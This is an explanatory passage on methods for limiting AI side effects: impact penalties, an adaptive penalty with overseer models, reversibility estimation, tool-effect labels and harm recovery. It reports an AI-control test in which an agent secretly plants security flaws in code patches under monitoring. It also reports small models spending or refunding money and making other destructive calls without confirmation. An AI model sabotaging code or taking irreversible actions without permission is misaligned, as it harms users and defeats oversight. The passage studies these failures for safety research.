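The early experiments took place in grid worlds of a few dozen squares, containing objects such as boxes and vases. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life. They reported that an agent could avoid many side effects by preserving its ability to pursue a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. Success in these small simulations is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a robot in a house or an agent with access to a company's files.

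A heavy penalty can stop the robot from doing its task. In the storeroom, suppose the crossing is worth 30 moves, so going around has a net value of 20 before the penalty. Staying put has no penalty and no value. Under relative reachability, the robot pushes the box at weights below about 70, goes around between 70 and 230, and doesn't move at higher weights. The designer has to find the middle range without knowing which harms the penalty will need to prevent.

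Overman and Bayati show what happens when the right weight changes over time. Their agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid that is full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. It can wait, which is the baseline, or move and risk harming the animals on the next square. They compared two versions of attainable utility preservation, one with a fixed weight of 0.2 and one that adjusted the weight as it ran.

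| 70-step example | Harm, summer | Longest wait, summer | Harm, winter | Longest wait, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 88 | 24 steps | 19 | 33 steps |
| Adjusted weight | 61 | 14 steps | 55 | 12 steps |

In summer the fixed weight led to more harm and more waiting. In winter it kept the agent still for up to 33 steps in a row, and the agent visited only 19 squares, compared with 36 for the adjusted version. The adjusted version did more harm in winter, but Overman and Bayati consider this the correct trade-off because each square held fewer animals and the agent earned more reward. Someone who cared mainly about the animals could reasonably prefer the fixed weight in winter.

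### Whose options, and which facts

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus, in their usual form, all measure what the robot itself could still do. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf without losing any of its own options, even though a shorter agent can no longer reach it. The penalty would be zero whatever weight the designer gave it.

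They answer this objection by counting other agents' goals, but their method needs a list of those agents and what they might want. Random auxiliary rewards need no such list, but they measure the robot's abilities. None of the methods described here both counts other agents' goals and works without a list. Klassen and colleagues also warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list could do more damage to goals that aren't on it. If the list contains the beaver and the raccoon but no turtle, the truck may spare the beaver by driving across the turtle's path. If the same program rewarded blocked goals instead of penalizing them, it could also plan to restrict other agents on purpose.

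All these methods also depend on the state representation. If the robot cannot tell a whole vase from a broken one, then in its model breaking the vase changes no fact, blocks no goal and puts no state out of reach. A robot that compared camera images pixel by pixel would need no list of facts, but a moving shadow could count as a bigger change than a crack in the vase. With an impact penalty, somebody still has to decide what the robot can perceive, even though the designer does not have to list harms.

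### Setting the penalty from results

Instead of choosing a penalty weight in advance, Overman and Bayati let it rise after harm and fall after safe actions. They also replace the auxiliary rewards with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score, such as small language models that review code. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, the penalty for an action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

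and the agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action has a high penalty if it looks very different to them from the cautious baseline a₀.

After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. The designer has chosen a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the weight becomes

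λ + η(ℓ − α).

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to offset the increase from one harmful action, so the weight balances out when one action in twenty is harmful, which is the 5% target.

The guarantee rests on the fact that a high enough weight makes the agent choose the baseline every time. That happens once λ reaches the largest value, over all states and actions, of

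(U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) / Δ(s, a).

Call this value λ*. The figure of 230 in the storeroom comes from the same calculation. If the baseline never causes a loss, no losses occur while the weight is at λ* or above, so the weight can't climb more than one step past λ*. Adding up all the changes in the weight then shows that after n actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight. Suppose λ* is 3, the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.3. The extra term is then 11/n. With a target of 5%, the average loss is at most 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

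The guarantee holds only if the baseline causes no loss and every other action looks at least slightly different to the overseers. If they barely notice a harmful action, λ* has to be very large, and the agent then gives up many harmless actions too. Somebody must also observe the losses. Overman and Bayati prove that reports can arrive late or contain random errors without ruining the result, but systematic errors don't cancel out. If people report only half of the harm, the method can hold reported harm at 5% while the true rate is 10%. The guarantee also concerns an average, so Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

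The main test used 300 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite. For each task, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one. Half the time, on average, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers reviewed each patch, and each overseer saw only four random files from the project. The minimal patch was the baseline.

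| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but the overseers added little. Picking the thorough patch at random one time in eleven, and the minimal patch otherwise, would also lead to flaws in about 5% of cases and solve about 13.5% of the tasks. The method solved 14.3%, a difference of two or three tasks in 300. Unlike a random choice, the method doesn't require knowing in advance how often the thorough patch is unsafe. In another test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. With a target of 5%, the method's rate of planted flaws in that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

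Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tempt players to lie, steal or betray. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the average game reward fell from 435 to 332. A language model judged the violations, and its judgments also determined the baseline action, which therefore had zero loss by construction. Neither the control method nor the reported results would have accounted for a harm that the model failed to recognize.

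### Whether an action can be undone

A simpler rule is to treat actions that nobody can reverse with special care. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to estimate reversibility from the order of events. A program sees two observations and learns to guess which came first. The change between them is probably irreversible if the program nearly always guesses correctly, as with a whole vase and a broken one, and probably reversible if it does no better than chance, as with an open door and a closed one. But this method doesn't measure what a reversal costs, such as the painter's bill for a marked wall.

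For software agents, the people who build a tool can state its effects directly. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools into four types. A pure tool only calculates, a read tool looks something up, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something that nobody can undo. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. An agent should get the user's confirmation before any destructive call, read a record before changing it, and never repeat a call that would take effect a second time, such as a payment. Because developers label each tool with its type, a program can check these rules by replaying the agent's calls, without a person or a language model as judge.

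Small language models don't follow such rules reliably. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 simulated office tasks, and it changed unrelated records in 10% of them. After training on examples of correct behavior with the same tools, it solved 99% of the tasks and nearly always asked for confirmation before destructive calls.

When Kovalenko and Redchych tested the model on 547 shopping tasks with tools it hadn't seen, its caution didn't carry over well.

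| Qwen3-4B on the shopping tasks | Tasks solved | Destructive calls without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 7 |
| After training on office tasks | 83% | 24 |
| Same, with effects in the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| Same, with extra examples of when to decline | 74% | 64 |

The trained model solved more tasks but was more likely to spend or refund money without permission. On tasks that involved buying an item, the trained versions tested at this stage paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. If the user then objected to the wording of the answer, the model paid again. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had linked asking to the names of the office tools, because it was never shown the tools' declared types. Adding the types to the descriptions and varying the tool names reduced unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, but the difference was not statistically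 significant. Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls after training. The results don't show how larger models behave.

A tool's declared type can also be wrong or too vague. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks are advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools in which such marks were widespread but too coarse to specify what a call does. For example, a tool that "updates a booking" might change a note that the clerk can restore, or release a seat that someone else then takes.

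### Repairing the damage

When prevention fails, an agent may still be able to limit the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery as a separate planning problem. The agent starts in a harmful state, looks for sequences of actions that end in a safe one, and should choose the sequence that people would rate highest. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' personal data in a company's public chat channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, posts the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned what happened.

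Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written recovery plans to find out what people value in a repair. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones that also dealt with the long term. Preferences varied with the setting; for example, consulting the user mattered more in scenarios about mental health support. Two people independently judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about whose interests and which risks should come first.

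They then trained a small model on these comparisons and had it choose among ten recovery plans written by a language model. On 50 simulated computer tasks, human judges preferred the resulting repairs to those of an unaided Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent about 67% of the time, a lead of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. When plans were chosen using a written list of criteria instead, judges preferred the repairs about 61% of the time, a lead of 75 points. These figures measure which repair people liked better, not how much of the damage either one reversed. The tests also assumed that the harm had already been detected, so the method can't repair a side effect that nobody has noticed.

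Some harm remains after even the best repair. Deleting a message, for example, doesn't make its readers forget it. Li and colleagues caution that the ability to recover could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. A cost model can weaken it in this way by including the repair but not the damage that remains. Suppose an agent posts files and sends 2% of them to the wrong channel. Cleaning up each mistake takes $30 of staff time, and in 30% of these cases someone reads the file first, which does $1,000 of harm. The expected cost is 0.02 × ($30 + 0.3 × $1,000) = $6.60 a post. If asking for confirmation costs $1 and prevents the mistake, the agent should ask every time. A planner that counts only the cleanup puts the expected cost at $0.60 and posts without asking.
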